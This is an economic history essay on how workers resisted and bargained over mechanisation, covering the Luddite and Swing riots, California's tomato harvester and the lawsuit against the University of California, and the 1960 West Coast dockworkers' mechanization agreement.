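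The growing number of weavers explains more of the early fall in pay. The historian Duncan Bythell, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, described weaving as easy to learn and possible to enter with little money. Thousands of people, including former spinners, took it up in the good years, and the number of weavers rose another 30% between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed. After the wars ended, nearly a third of a million soldiers were discharged in 1816 and 1817, which added to the surplus of labour.

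War also hurt trade when Britain's blockade of Napoleon's ports led the United States to close its own ports to British ships in 1809, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 made food expensive. These shocks help to explain why the riots broke out when they did, but not the whole decline in weavers' pay, which continued through the 1820s, long after the wars had ended. A document from 1827, reprinted in UMass Dartmouth's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* (2017), blamed the "double pressure" of weak demand and more productive looms, which seems about right for that decade.

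Allen's dates allow the power loom a larger role in the collapse of weavers' earnings. He calculated those earnings by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's expenses from the price of cloth, and found that they stayed above building labourers' earnings until about 1817. By his estimates, the worst of the collapse came when power looms were spreading. The two series measure different things, since Allen's is for a good weaver making particular cloths, and the choice between them greatly affects how much of the fall in earnings before 1820 can be blamed on the power loom.

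Allen also argues that the weavers' prosperity encouraged the use of power looms. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver, but it covered its costs because it saved expensive labour. Allen calculates that at the prices of 1800 to 1814 a power loom needed about 38 passes a minute to earn a 15% return, provided the mill also had a machine to prepare the yarn. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, it would have needed about 64, a speed that took nearly two more decades of improvement to reach. Ulster's linen industry provides a rough check on this argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but manufacturers there still used hand weavers in the 1840s, when labour was cheap, and began to switch in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed up wages.

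The weavers who attacked power looms in 1812 were mostly wrong to blame the looms for their existing poverty. Destroying every power loom in the country that year would have restored very little of their lost pay. But they were right that the looms would threaten their work. If each loom did the work of two hand weavers, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do nearly as much as all the hand weavers in the cotton trade.

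The economic historian David Landes thought so many men stayed in the trade out of obstinacy, because they would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the answer but give more weight to the lack of other jobs. In 1820, all the power-loom factories together employed about 11,000 people, and much of the work went to women and children at lower pay.

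### Bargaining by riot

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm called much of the machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way for workers to conduct disputes before they had modern trade unions. A merchant's frames were scattered through villages where he could not guard them, so breaking a few was a good way to make him negotiate over wages. Many historians had treated machine-breaking as sad and pointless. In Hobsbawm's summary, they sympathised with the workers but believed mechanisation was bound to win. He thought this view hid how the disputes had really worked.

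The knitters fit this description well. They started by disabling frames, stopped when the hosiers offered better prices, and started again when the offers failed. In one public address they thanked by name the firms that had agreed to pay more, which implied that those firms' frames were safe.

Griffin's review of later research broadly supports Hobsbawm, since in most major outbreaks people attacked machines that had been around for years, and did so after a slump or after employers began to use them differently. But it corrects his view that machine-breaking happened where unions hardly existed. The Wiltshire shearmen had a union called the Brief Institution, and Randall ranks the croppers' organisations among the strongest craft unions outside London. By contrast, the historian Matthew Roberts found that neither unions nor appeals to the law were central in the Nottinghamshire villages.

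The bargaining theory fits the Yorkshire croppers and the Lancashire weavers less well. They wanted the new machines gone, because a higher piece rate would do little for workers whose employers no longer needed them. The undamaged shears at Honley show that they were not rebelling blindly, but their aim left far less room for a compromise than the knitters had, and by 1812 the large mill owners did not want to offer one.

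### What the violence won and what it cost

The government treated the attacks almost as an insurrection. Breaking a stocking frame was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make it a hanging offence, and it became law by early March. George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, had warned that the death penalty would backfire because his informants refused to give evidence that might get a man hanged. The government also sent troops. Randall cites an estimate that, including the local militia, perhaps 35,000 soldiers were available to face the Luddites by May. Magistrates ran networks of spies and probably tortured some suspects.

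Most of the machine-breaking was over by the end of April, but the trials went on into the following year. Randall counts five men transported from Nottingham, while History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* gives seven. The courts at Lancaster sentenced eight people to death, four of them for food riots, and 17 to transportation. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder. Eight days later they hanged another 14, including men convicted of the attack on Rawfolds. Gunfire had already killed at least eight attackers at Bulwell, Rawfolds and Middleton.

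Many of those who died attacking the machines were people whose own livelihoods were not threatened by them. Neither of the men killed at Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade, and the dead at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Loyalty to neighbours and anger over the price of food probably motivated them more than any loss they expected from the machines.

In return, the Wiltshire shearmen gained several years, which for an older man might have been most of his remaining working life. The knitters got the old prices for one summer and some further increases that winter. The Yorkshire croppers cleared the frames out of most small workshops, and the masters had not put them back by the summer of 1812. The Lancashire weavers destroyed one large mill and stopped another, but won no concession on power looms.

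Whether this was worth the risk depends on when and where it was done. Hiding jack-wires in a church in early 1811 risked little and helped to get the hosiers to negotiate. A year later the easy targets were gone, soldiers guarded the rest, and the penalty had risen. Attackers of a fortified mill then had a small chance of success and a high risk of death, and even a victory at Rawfolds would have left the other large mills running. The croppers stood to lose enough to make desperate measures understandable, but it is hard to justify that attack by what it could have achieved.

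History Today concludes that legislation held back the spread of machinery more than crime did. If so, the workers who spent years petitioning Parliament had picked the right target. But they had little influence over it, because fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832.

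## Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

In 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines in the largest episode of machine-breaking in British history. The machines separated grain from its husks, which men had traditionally done by beating the crop with a flail, a staff with a swinging stick at the end. Threshing by hand lasted through the winter, when farms had little other work, and provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, according to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020). One Canterbury landowner said that his parish, which had no machines, had 23 barns where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

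Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. A water-driven machine raised output per worker about tenfold. A horse-driven one raised it about fivefold, so three people could do the winter's work of fifteen, and farmers often gave the remaining jobs to women and children, whom they could pay less. Caprettini and Voth point out that the machines created no skilled jobs to replace the unskilled ones, so labourers could not expect new tasks to make up for the loss.

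Early threshing machines were expensive and unreliable, and they spread quickly only after 1810. Soon afterwards, men discharged after the Napoleonic Wars came home looking for work. Losing threshing work to a machine harmed a labourer more when he had no other job to go to.

Using an 1834 survey of parishes, Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures appear to be increases from summer to winter, because the article also puts average winter unemployment at 12.8% and the average rise from summer at 5.5 percentage points. Summer unemployment was no higher in places with machines, which is consistent with the machines taking away winter work. But rioters had destroyed many of the machines by 1834, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the harm.

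### The riots

On 24 August 1830, about two dozen men broke a threshing machine at Wingmore, a hamlet near Elham in east Kent. They had first warned local farmers, and they targeted those who ignored the warning. The gang grew over the next month. When the first machine-breakers came to trial, the court jailed them for four days, although it could have transported them for seven years. Griffin explains that workers elsewhere took the light sentence as vindication, and the attacks spread.

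Farmers began to receive threatening letters signed "Swing", perhaps after the swinging stick of the flail, and "Captain Swing" became the name of an imaginary leader. Between 1830 and 1832 there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

The rioters had other grievances besides machines. In the Weald, a district of Kent and Sussex, crowds mostly demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief, which parishes paid out of a local property tax. Many small farmers there offered to support the labourers in return for help getting the clergy to reduce tithes. Further west, groups that had broken a farmer's machine often asked him to pay them for breaking it.

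### Whether the machines caused the riots

The rioters wanted many things, so historians disagree about how much the machines mattered. Mokyr and colleagues suggested that others had "greatly exaggerated" the role of fear of machinery in both the Luddite and the Swing riots. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2018) quotes and disputes this view. Other explanations for the Swing riots include bad harvests, Irish migrant labour, the way parishes ran poor relief, and news of the revolution in France.

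To find out which parishes had threshing machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, mostly for farms on sale or to let. They added the machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture, then compared 9,674 parishes. At least one riot broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without. After they controlled for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from Elham and a few other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

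This simple comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect on the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Something else, such as bad relations between farmers and labourers, may have encouraged both machines and riots, which would exaggerate it. The advertisements also miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which appear in the advertisements.

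Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that made farmers more likely to buy a machine but gave labourers no other reason to riot, and chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to sow on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Unrest among labourers could not affect a parish's soil, so if parishes with light soil had both more machines and more riots, the machines are a likely reason for the riots.

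Other things being equal, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded threshing machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 riots per machine. Allowing for differences between regions raises the estimate to about 6.6.

These estimates are more than fifteen times as large as the simple correlation. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to cautious farmers and missing records, which would both make the effect look too small in the simple comparison. But missing records can also make the soil estimate too large, because it is measured in riots per *recorded* machine. If the sources list only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, then 0.034 recorded machines correspond to about 0.3 real ones, and the effect of each real machine is about 0.7 riots.

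The estimate of 6.5 riots per recorded machine also implies too many riots. The sources recorded about 600 machines, which would account for some 3,900 riots, but the data contain only about 3,000. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine. At 3 riots each, the machines would account for about 60% of the riots, whereas the simple correlation implies about 7%.

The soil method also fails if soil affected riots other than through threshing machines. Parishes on light soil grew more wheat, so the poor harvests of 1828 and 1829 may have hit them differently. Even a small effect like this would matter, because dividing by 0.034 magnifies it about thirtyfold. Caprettini and Voth checked that soil type was unrelated to population density, spending on poor relief and unrest before 1830. Those checks make lasting differences between parishes an unlikely explanation,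 but they cannot rule out a shock that hit wheat districts just before the riots. An earlier version of the study used suitability for wheat and the availability of water power instead of soil type, and it also found more riots where conditions favoured the machines. There is good evidence that threshing machines caused many of the riots, but the number cannot be estimated precisely.

### Where labourers had something to fall back on

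If people fight hardest when they have no better option, threshing machines should have led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes in half by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, with the split at about 74 kilometres. They found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half, and they think this is because labourers there could more easily leave for the towns instead of protesting.

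Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on common land until enclosure made it private property. Threshing machines were associated with many more riots in areas with more enclosure than average, and the link was much weaker elsewhere. According to the 2018 summary, the link was also weaker in parishes with more generous poor relief.

Caprettini and Voth call these results only suggestive. The soil method loses its statistical power when the sample is cut in half, so the comparisons rest on simple correlations and have the same flaws. Still, the machines seem to have provoked less unrest where labourers could fall back on a town job, a cow on the common or parish relief, even though these are quite different kinds of support. The contrast between the scribblers of Yorkshire and those of the west of England fits this pattern.

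### What the labourers won

Many farmers raised wages during the riots and cut them once the danger had passed. By 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were complaining to the magistrates that their parish had broken its agreement. Some landowners, however, began to let small plots, called allotments, to labourers.

The labourers had more lasting success against the machines. Griffin reports that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s, which he considers arguably the riots' greatest success. Farmers who tried to repair or replace their machines risked arson. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* (Griffin, 2009) shows that these attacks continued well after the trials. At Whitstable, in January 1831, someone set fire to a farm whose owner had received three threatening letters about his threshing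 machine. At Barham, in July 1831, men destroyed a farmer's machine nine months after machine-breakers had first targeted him.

*Captain Swing* describes the typical rioter as a man in his late twenties. If he worked until he was sixty, a ten-year delay in the spread of threshing machines would protect his winter work for about a third of his remaining working life.

The riots may have held back technology for longer than that. Voth and Caprettini reported in a 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, that technology adoption and the rate of patenting "slowed down for decades" in the affected areas. Their 2018 summary says that farmers there avoided other new machines as well as threshers, and that after 1830 patenting was higher in places further from the riots. Neither finding appears in the article they published in 2020. The claim about farm machines is easier to believe because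 it agrees with what Griffin found in the districts. Geography could also explain the patent figures, since the riots were concentrated in the rural south and east, while much of England's industry was growing in the Midlands and the north.

Delaying threshing machines probably harmed the rest of society less than banning spinning machines would have. Threshing machines saved labour but did not produce more grain, and the labour they saved had little other use in winter in a parish full of unemployed men. The farmer saved wages, but he and his neighbours then paid for the men's relief through the property tax. Cobbett, who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that both farmers and labourers would be better off if the men threshed by hand. That argument is weaker wherever displaced men could find other work, and it does not excuse the arson, which destroyed crops and buildings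 as well as machines.

### The punishments

The courts heard 1,976 cases and sentenced 252 people to death, but by Merriman's figures the authorities hanged only 19, all but three of them for arson. The courts also jailed 644 people and sentenced 505 to transportation, of whom 481 sailed for Australia.

The risk depended heavily on where and when a man took part. The first machine-breakers in Kent got four days in jail. Hampshire's riots were no more intense than those in Kent or Sussex, but the government set up a special court there, and 117 Hampshire men were transported, compared with 25 people from Kent and 17 from Sussex. Judging by the first Kent sentences, a Hampshire labourer who joined a crowd in November 1830 could expect a light punishment. Robert Mason, awaiting transportation in Winchester gaol, wrote to his prosecutor that he had not known that what he did was a fault, "much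 less a 'FELONY'".

Farm labourers as a group gained a lot from a decade of winter work. Even those who had not joined the riots benefited, while the few whom the courts singled out for punishment lost their homes and families or their lives.

### The riots and the Reform Act

The riots also helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, though the rioters did not benefit from it. The Act gave seats in Parliament to the growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more men of property. An election in the spring of 1831 had served as a referendum on the reform. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, who supported reform.

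Each extra riot nearby raised that share by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, and the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before the riots peaked. Aidt and Franck think voters who saw the violence up close backed a limited reform to prevent a revolution.

They conclude that the riots explain about half of the rise in the reformers' average share, from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. That seems a little high for this estimate. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points per riot comes to 4.5 points, or about a third of the rise. Their other methods give larger effects.

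The riots seem to have influenced voters more than politicians. In March 1831, before the election, the Commons passed the reform bill's second reading by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck studied how each member voted and found that petitions, peaceful campaigning and urban violence won votes for reform, but rural violence did not.

The Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm labourers the vote. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law. Merriman thinks the riots probably contributed to it indirectly. The law ended the system under which parishes topped up labourers' wages. It also led to the building of workhouses, which separated families and held some 200,000 people by 1841.

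## The tomato harvester and the publicly funded loss of farm jobs

In the 1960s, California's tomato pickers lost their work to a machine that scientists at a public university had helped invent. Taxpayers, including the pickers, had paid for part of the research, whereas English farmers had bought their threshing machines with their own money.

Mechanical harvesting required a new tomato as well as a new machine. Hand pickers went through each field of canning tomatoes several times, taking the fruit as it ripened. A machine takes the whole plant in a single pass, so all the fruit has to ripen together and survive rough handling. At the University of California's Davis campus, the plant breeder Jack Hanna worked on a suitable tomato while the engineer Coby Lorenzen designed the machine. They began working together in 1949. By 1961 the manufacturer Blackwelder was selling a harvester and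 recommending Hanna's VF145 tomato for it, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts*. About a dozen workers rode on each machine, picking out green fruit and clods of dirt. The agricultural economics magazine *Choices* (2012) reported that harvesting a ton this way took 2.9 hours of labour, 60% less than by hand.

At first few growers wanted the machine, because they had cheap labour. Under the bracero programme, which began in 1942, the US government admitted Mexican men on temporary farm contracts. In the programme's last years these men made up 80% to 90% of tomato harvest workers, and their wages had barely changed for a decade. Hanna had worried that growers might one day "run out of nationalities to do our hard work". The programme ended in 1964, and the next year tomato workers' wages rose by about a quarter. Machines picked 20% of the crop in 1965, 70% in 1966 and nearly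 all of it by 1970.

### Jobs lost and jobs regained

The United Farm Workers, the union led by Cesar Chavez, said in The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* that the tomato harvest employed 50,000 workers in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, a loss of 32,000 jobs. Economists who modelled the industry measured weeks of work rather than the number of workers.

| | Share of crop picked by machine | Crop (million tons) | Weeks of harvest-season work |
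|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.5% | 3.0 | 378,500 |
| 1966 | 70% | 3.1 | 288,600 |
| 1970 | 100% | 3.4 | 155,200 |
| 1972 | 100% | 4.5 | 206,800 |
| 1975 | 100% | 7.3 | 252,600 |

Between 1964 and 1972 the weeks of work fell by 45%, while the union's count of workers fell by 64%. Both figures can be right if the remaining workers had longer seasons. Growers planted far more tomatoes once harvesting was cheaper, and by 1975 the larger crop had restored over two-fifths of the weeks of work lost by 1970. The union acknowledged the recovery and put the workforce at 27,000 in 1976.

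In *Mechanical Harvesting and the California Tomato Industry*, Brandt and French (1983) simulated the industry with and without the machine. They found that the larger crop created work in canneries, transport and the fields before harvest, which offset much but not all of the lost harvest labour. The new jobs tended to need more skill and pay better, so a displaced picker could not count on getting one.

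The figure of 32,000 also needs care because most of the pickers in 1964 were braceros, who would have lost the right to work in California even without the harvester. The machine mainly hurt the resident workers who would otherwise have taken over the picking at rising wages. Flavio Martinez, a former bracero who had settled in California, remembered 1965 as a good year. Hand pickers then earned an average of $1.65 an hour, while growers paid sorters on the new machines $1.40. His story appears in Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), a pamphlet by the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that campaigned for small farmers and the rural poor.

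The next machine clearly displaced existing workers. In 1976 growers began fitting harvesters with electronic eyes, which cut the sorting crew from 15 to 20 people down to two to six. Martinez went back to the ranch where he had worked for eight years and found that the foreman had no job for him. The Action Project estimated that the electronic sorters replaced 5,000 workers in that year's harvest. The state Assembly's research office expected the total to reach 24,000, while another estimate from the time put it at 12,000 to 14,000. Even the lower range is about half of the 1976 workforce, and this time there was no growth in planting to offset the loss.

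Growers had reasons besides cost for buying the sorters. Bernell Harlan, who grew 800 acres of tomatoes, admitted that electronic sorting cost him more than hand sorting. Many of his 155 workers had joined a strike in 1974. After installing the sorters, he kept 44 of the workers, and he said the machines let a grower "get rid of the trouble makers".

### Could the winners have paid the pickers?

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the gains from the original harvester with all public and private spending on its development. They estimated a gross social return of about 1,000%, or roughly ten dollars of gain for each dollar of research. They found that the return would still have been highly favourable if displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. But the pickers had no union, so they demanded no compensation and received none.

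By this calculation the harvester passed the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the winners could have compensated the losers in full, but it was not a Pareto improvement. Schmitz and Seckler still called for policies to share the benefits and costs of new technology more equally.

The 1,000% return compares the gains with the cost of the research, which was small, so it can be high even if the pickers' losses exceed the gains. Suppose the machine brings a gain of $10 for each research dollar. The gross return is 1,000% whether the pickers lose $5 or $12, but the machine passes the test in the first case and fails in the second.

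Later estimates allow a rough comparison of the gains with the losses. In *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, Kim, Schaible and colleagues calculated what these three groups gained between 1960 and 1977, deliberately leaving out the displaced workers. Assuming hand pickers would have stayed available at the wages of the time, consumers gained $297 million, growers $70 million and processors $70 million, about $437 million in all.

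These gains have to be weighed against the 32,000 lost jobs. Martinez worked ten to twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for the eight weeks of the harvest. At the hand picker's rate of $1.65 an hour, a season of those hours paid about $1,000. Replacing that income for 32,000 people every year from 1966 to 1977 would have cost about $390 million, which the winners could just have afforded. If pickers' wages would otherwise have doubled, the gains rise to about $1.1 billion, but each lost job would also have been worth twice as much.

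The harvester therefore passes the test comfortably only if many of the displaced pickers found other work, which is likely but undocumented. According to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, for the most part nobody identified the losers. Consumers gained about $1.50 per American over the whole period, too little to notice, while a picker who found no other work lost $1,000 every year.

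In 1970, researchers urged the government to train farm workers for other jobs before the machines arrived, according to Martin (2024) in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, which was written for a group that campaigns for lower immigration.

### The farm workers' case against the university

By 1975 the farm workers had a union and a state law protecting their right to organise. In August 1976, 250 unemployed tomato workers picketed the Davis campus. The union tried to bargain over machines in its contracts, but growers who agreed to limits had to compete with others who had not. The union then turned to the legislature. In 1977 Assemblyman Art Torres introduced one bill to require a study of the social effects before the state paid for mechanisation research, and another to tax those who profited from the machines and use the money to help displaced workers. Both bills failed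 in committee.

In February 1978 the union told the regents, who govern the university, that it did not oppose mechanisation. It congratulated the university on doing "a very good half of the job" and said the other half was to help the people whose work the machines had taken.

This was a stronger complaint than any English labourers could make against a farmer with a threshing machine, because the university was spending public money, including the pickers' own taxes, on research intended to make the pickers unnecessary. If the machines left them on welfare, the public would pay for that too. The union calculated that the farm industry itself supplied only 6.5% of the money for mechanisation research in 1975–76. Another 17.6% came from levies that growers and processors voted to impose on their own crops, so the union's figure makes the taxpayers' share look a little too large. State and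 federal taxpayers still paid about three-quarters.

The growers, unlike the pickers, had influence over how the university spent this money. According to the Action Project, professors had to find outside funds for research staff and supplies, so a private donor could influence four dollars of university research by giving one. After Chavez led a strike of lettuce workers in 1970, the lettuce growers gave the university $13,500 towards a mechanical picker, and the engineer who built it said that "the machine won't strike". None of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying how such machines affected farm workers. When William Friedland, a sociologist at its Santa Cruz campus, proposed to study the lettuce harvester's effects, the university declined to fund him.

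The union asked for an independent study and a fund for displaced workers, not a veto over research. The fund would have actually paid the compensation that Schmitz and Seckler had calculated on paper. James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agriculture, replied that the university "does not decide public policy or compensate losers among conflicting societal interests".

### The lawsuit

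In 1979 the Action Project and 19 farm workers, represented by the legal aid group California Rural Legal Assistance, sued in state court to stop the university from using state money to develop farm machines. Their lawyers said the machines would put 120,000 labourers out of work. TIME covered the suit in an article titled *Rural Luddites*, though it conceded that the group had not gone quite as far as smashing machines.

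The plaintiffs also spoke for small growers, who could not afford the harvester or had too little land to make it profitable. They said the machine had driven 3,500 growers out of business, and Ildi Carlisle-Cummins, who wrote a history of it, puts the loss at 4,428 out of 5,000. Other figures show only 1,072 growers in 1964 and 845 in 1975, so the number of farms that closed is very uncertain, but the average grower's acreage rose steeply.

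Most of the suit failed before the trial ruling. The plaintiffs had alleged that some regents held interests in companies that profited from the research, and that using public funds to help private producers was an illegal gift. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported that the plaintiffs dropped these claims or the court dismissed them. The remaining claim was under the Hatch Act of 1887, the federal law that funds agricultural research stations.

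In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh of Alameda County ruled for the plaintiffs on that claim. He held that the Hatch Act and later federal laws required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers in federally funded research. He also interpreted the Act as meant to help consumers and maintain employment. He gave the university 90 days to produce a plan and told it to expect to report to the court annually for five years.

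Even this victory could do little for pickers who had already lost their jobs. Marsh's order put small farmers first and awarded no compensation, and machines had been harvesting the whole crop since 1970.

The university appealed and won in May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989), three judges of the California Court of Appeal noted that the phrase "small family farmer" appears nowhere in the Hatch Act. They reasoned that when a statute does not address a question, a court should accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge. That agency, the US Department of Agriculture, had approved the university's procedures without requiring a review of who gained or lost. Congress had also passed separate laws to help small farms, which suggested that it had not meant the Hatch Act to do so.

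The judges declined to debate farm policy and pointed out that the trial court had never found that the research harmed anyone. After ten years of litigation, no court had decided whether the farm workers' complaint was true.

### How good the university's answers were

The university argued that it should choose research on scientific merit alone, and its lawyer warned that outside interference would make research political. This is a serious objection to Marsh's order, under which a judge would have supervised research priorities for years. It is a much weaker objection to the union's proposed fund, because a tax on harvesting machines would have left engineers free to design them, although it might have made the machines harder to sell. Growers' money was also already influencing what the engineers chose to design.

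The university was probably right about consumer prices. The union objected that the price of canned tomatoes had risen by 111% since 1964, compared with 90% for all food. But many other things affect that price, so the comparison doesn't show what a can would have cost without the harvester. Brandt and French found that the harvester lowered prices, and Kim and colleagues estimated that consumers received about two-thirds of the gains. The effect on any one can was small. The Action Project estimated that the growers' saving of $7.25 a ton, if passed on in full, would have cut the retail price by 3%.

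Defenders of the harvester also credit it with keeping the industry in California. Their argument echoes Ricardo's warning about capital moving abroad, and it was believable in the early 1960s. Del Monte had already set up operations in Mexico, and the canning of white asparagus, which no machine could harvest, left the state. But strawberry growers, whom experts had also expected to fail without braceros, kept picking by hand and recovered. The threat of moving was even weaker by the time of the electronic sorter, when a few California companies packed 85% of the nation's tomato products. Growers like Harlan paid extra for sorters to be rid of a union, not to stay in business.

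Lower prices and the industry's survival were good reasons to build the harvester, but they don't explain why the pickers should have borne the losses. The university had helped create the gains and could have asked the legislature to set some aside for them. Kendrick was right that a university is badly placed to run a compensation scheme. But the university had also successfully lobbied against a budget rule that would have made it report on the social effects of its research, so it was resisting the people responsible for deciding public policy.

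### What the campaign changed

The critics won some changes. Bad publicity led the university to open a Small Farm Center in 1979, and in 1985 the Action Project helped write a state bill that funded a programme in sustainable agriculture, according to the Switzer Network. Neither the center nor the programme compensated anyone for a lost job.

The campaign may also have slowed the development of later machines. Martin writes that research on labour-saving machinery declined sharply in the 1970s, partly because of lawsuits and partly because growers needed machines less as the supply of farm workers grew. He told Capital Public Radio that young engineers saw such work as too controversial to help their careers and moved on to other things. In 1978 the union had predicted that machines would soon take over the harvesting of several crops, including lettuce and celery. Decades later, workers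 in the Salinas Valley were still picking both by hand, and one grower there could find only half of the roughly 30 workers he wanted to harvest his broccoli.

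## The shipping container and the dockworkers who sold their consent

The tomato pickers had no union when the harvester arrived, and nobody paid them for the work they lost. Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast had a union that could close the ports from San Diego to Seattle. In 1960 they agreed to let employers mechanise the docks in return for a fund of $29 million.

Most packaged goods then travelled as break-bulk cargo, meaning men loaded them piece by piece. Longshoremen (the American term for dockworkers) built loads of sacks, crates and barrels on the pier, and a winch lifted each load into the ship in a sling. Men in the hold then stowed every piece by hand. A tight stow used all the space and kept the cargo from shifting at sea. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* calls it the pride of the skilled longshoreman.

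A shipping container is a standard metal box that workers can pack at a factory or warehouse far from the sea. A crane moves the whole box between truck and ship, so nobody on the dock has to handle the goods. Waterfront Action reports that containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850, a fall of 92%.

Longshoremen had already seen machines reduce the labor needed to handle single cargoes. When raw sugar came in bags, five gangs needed seven ten-hour shifts to unload a ship, or 6,650 hours of work in all. In 1942 shippers began sending sugar loose and moving it on conveyor belts, and the same job took 1,000 hours.

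### What the dockworkers expected

For years the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) resisted mechanisation. According to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, the union's president, Harry Bridges, and other leaders came to think they could hold out only so long before a showdown. In 1957 a union investigation concluded that the ILWU could probably accept machines fully and still protect its members.

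Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives two more reasons why the union changed its mind. Longshore labour was expensive, so trucks and railways were already taking cargo that had once moved along the coast by ship. Blocking the machines would not have brought that cargo back. The union also feared that if it refused to change, the government would impose a worse settlement.

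The union was right that machines would take much of its members' work, as figures from Keesling show. The tonnages in those figures include the full weight of general cargo and one-fifth of the weight of dry bulk cargo.

| Pacific coast ports | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
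| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Cargo nearly tripled between 1960 and 1977, but hours worked fell by half. The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast dropped from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977).

Some ports lost far more than others. Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, bought container cranes early and had room to store the boxes, with direct road and rail links inland. By the mid-1970s most shipping had left the San Francisco waterfront. If the union had refused containers, San Francisco would still have lacked the land and railways that Oakland had, so Carlsson's claim that the 1960 agreement killed the port seems too strong.

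### The work rules the union gave up

The two sides signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement on 18 October 1960. Its opening clauses, in the text published as ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* (1960), let employers change methods of work, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The main changes to the rules were these:

| | Old rule | New rule |
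|---|---|---|
| Weight of a sling load | At most 2,100 pounds for many goods | The old limit stayed for hand-built loads moved in the old way. Otherwise the employer decided, within safe limits |
| Moving goods between truck and ship | Longshoremen set the cargo down on the pier and put it on another pallet | Cargo could go straight across |
| Men in the hold | Usually eight, with four working while four rested | At least four, plus two for unloading by hand or four for loading by hand |

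The agreement still barred employers from imposing a "speed up", which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker. But higher output from machines or smaller crews did not count as one. If the two sides could not agree on the crew for a new method, the men had to keep working under the employer's choice while the dispute went through the grievance procedure.

Employers could also cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, one day's share of their annual contribution, if the union ignored a ruling or a port stopped work in breach of the agreement.

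### What the fund paid for

Employers had put $1.5 million into a fund under a 1959 contract. They now promised another $5 million a year for five and a half years, bringing the total to $29 million. The money came from a charge on the tonnage longshoremen handled. The annual payment equalled about 5% of the coast's longshore wage bill in 1960.

In return for their consent, fully registered longshoremen received several guarantees, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) sets out:

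- Employers could not lay them off because of mechanisation.
- If mechanisation cut the average work of a group of longshoremen below 140 hours in four weeks (35 hours a week), the fund made up the difference at their basic hourly rate.
- A man with 25 years' service received $7,920 on retiring at 65, on top of his pension. He could instead retire between 62 and 65 and take the money at $220 a month for three years.
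- The fund paid up to $7,920 for permanent disability and up to $5,000 to the family of a man who died.

The pay guarantee did not cover work lost in an economic slump, and if the fund ran short, the agreement reduced all the benefits in proportion. Employers therefore knew in advance the most they would have to pay, while the longshoremen bore the risk that machines would eliminate more work than expected.

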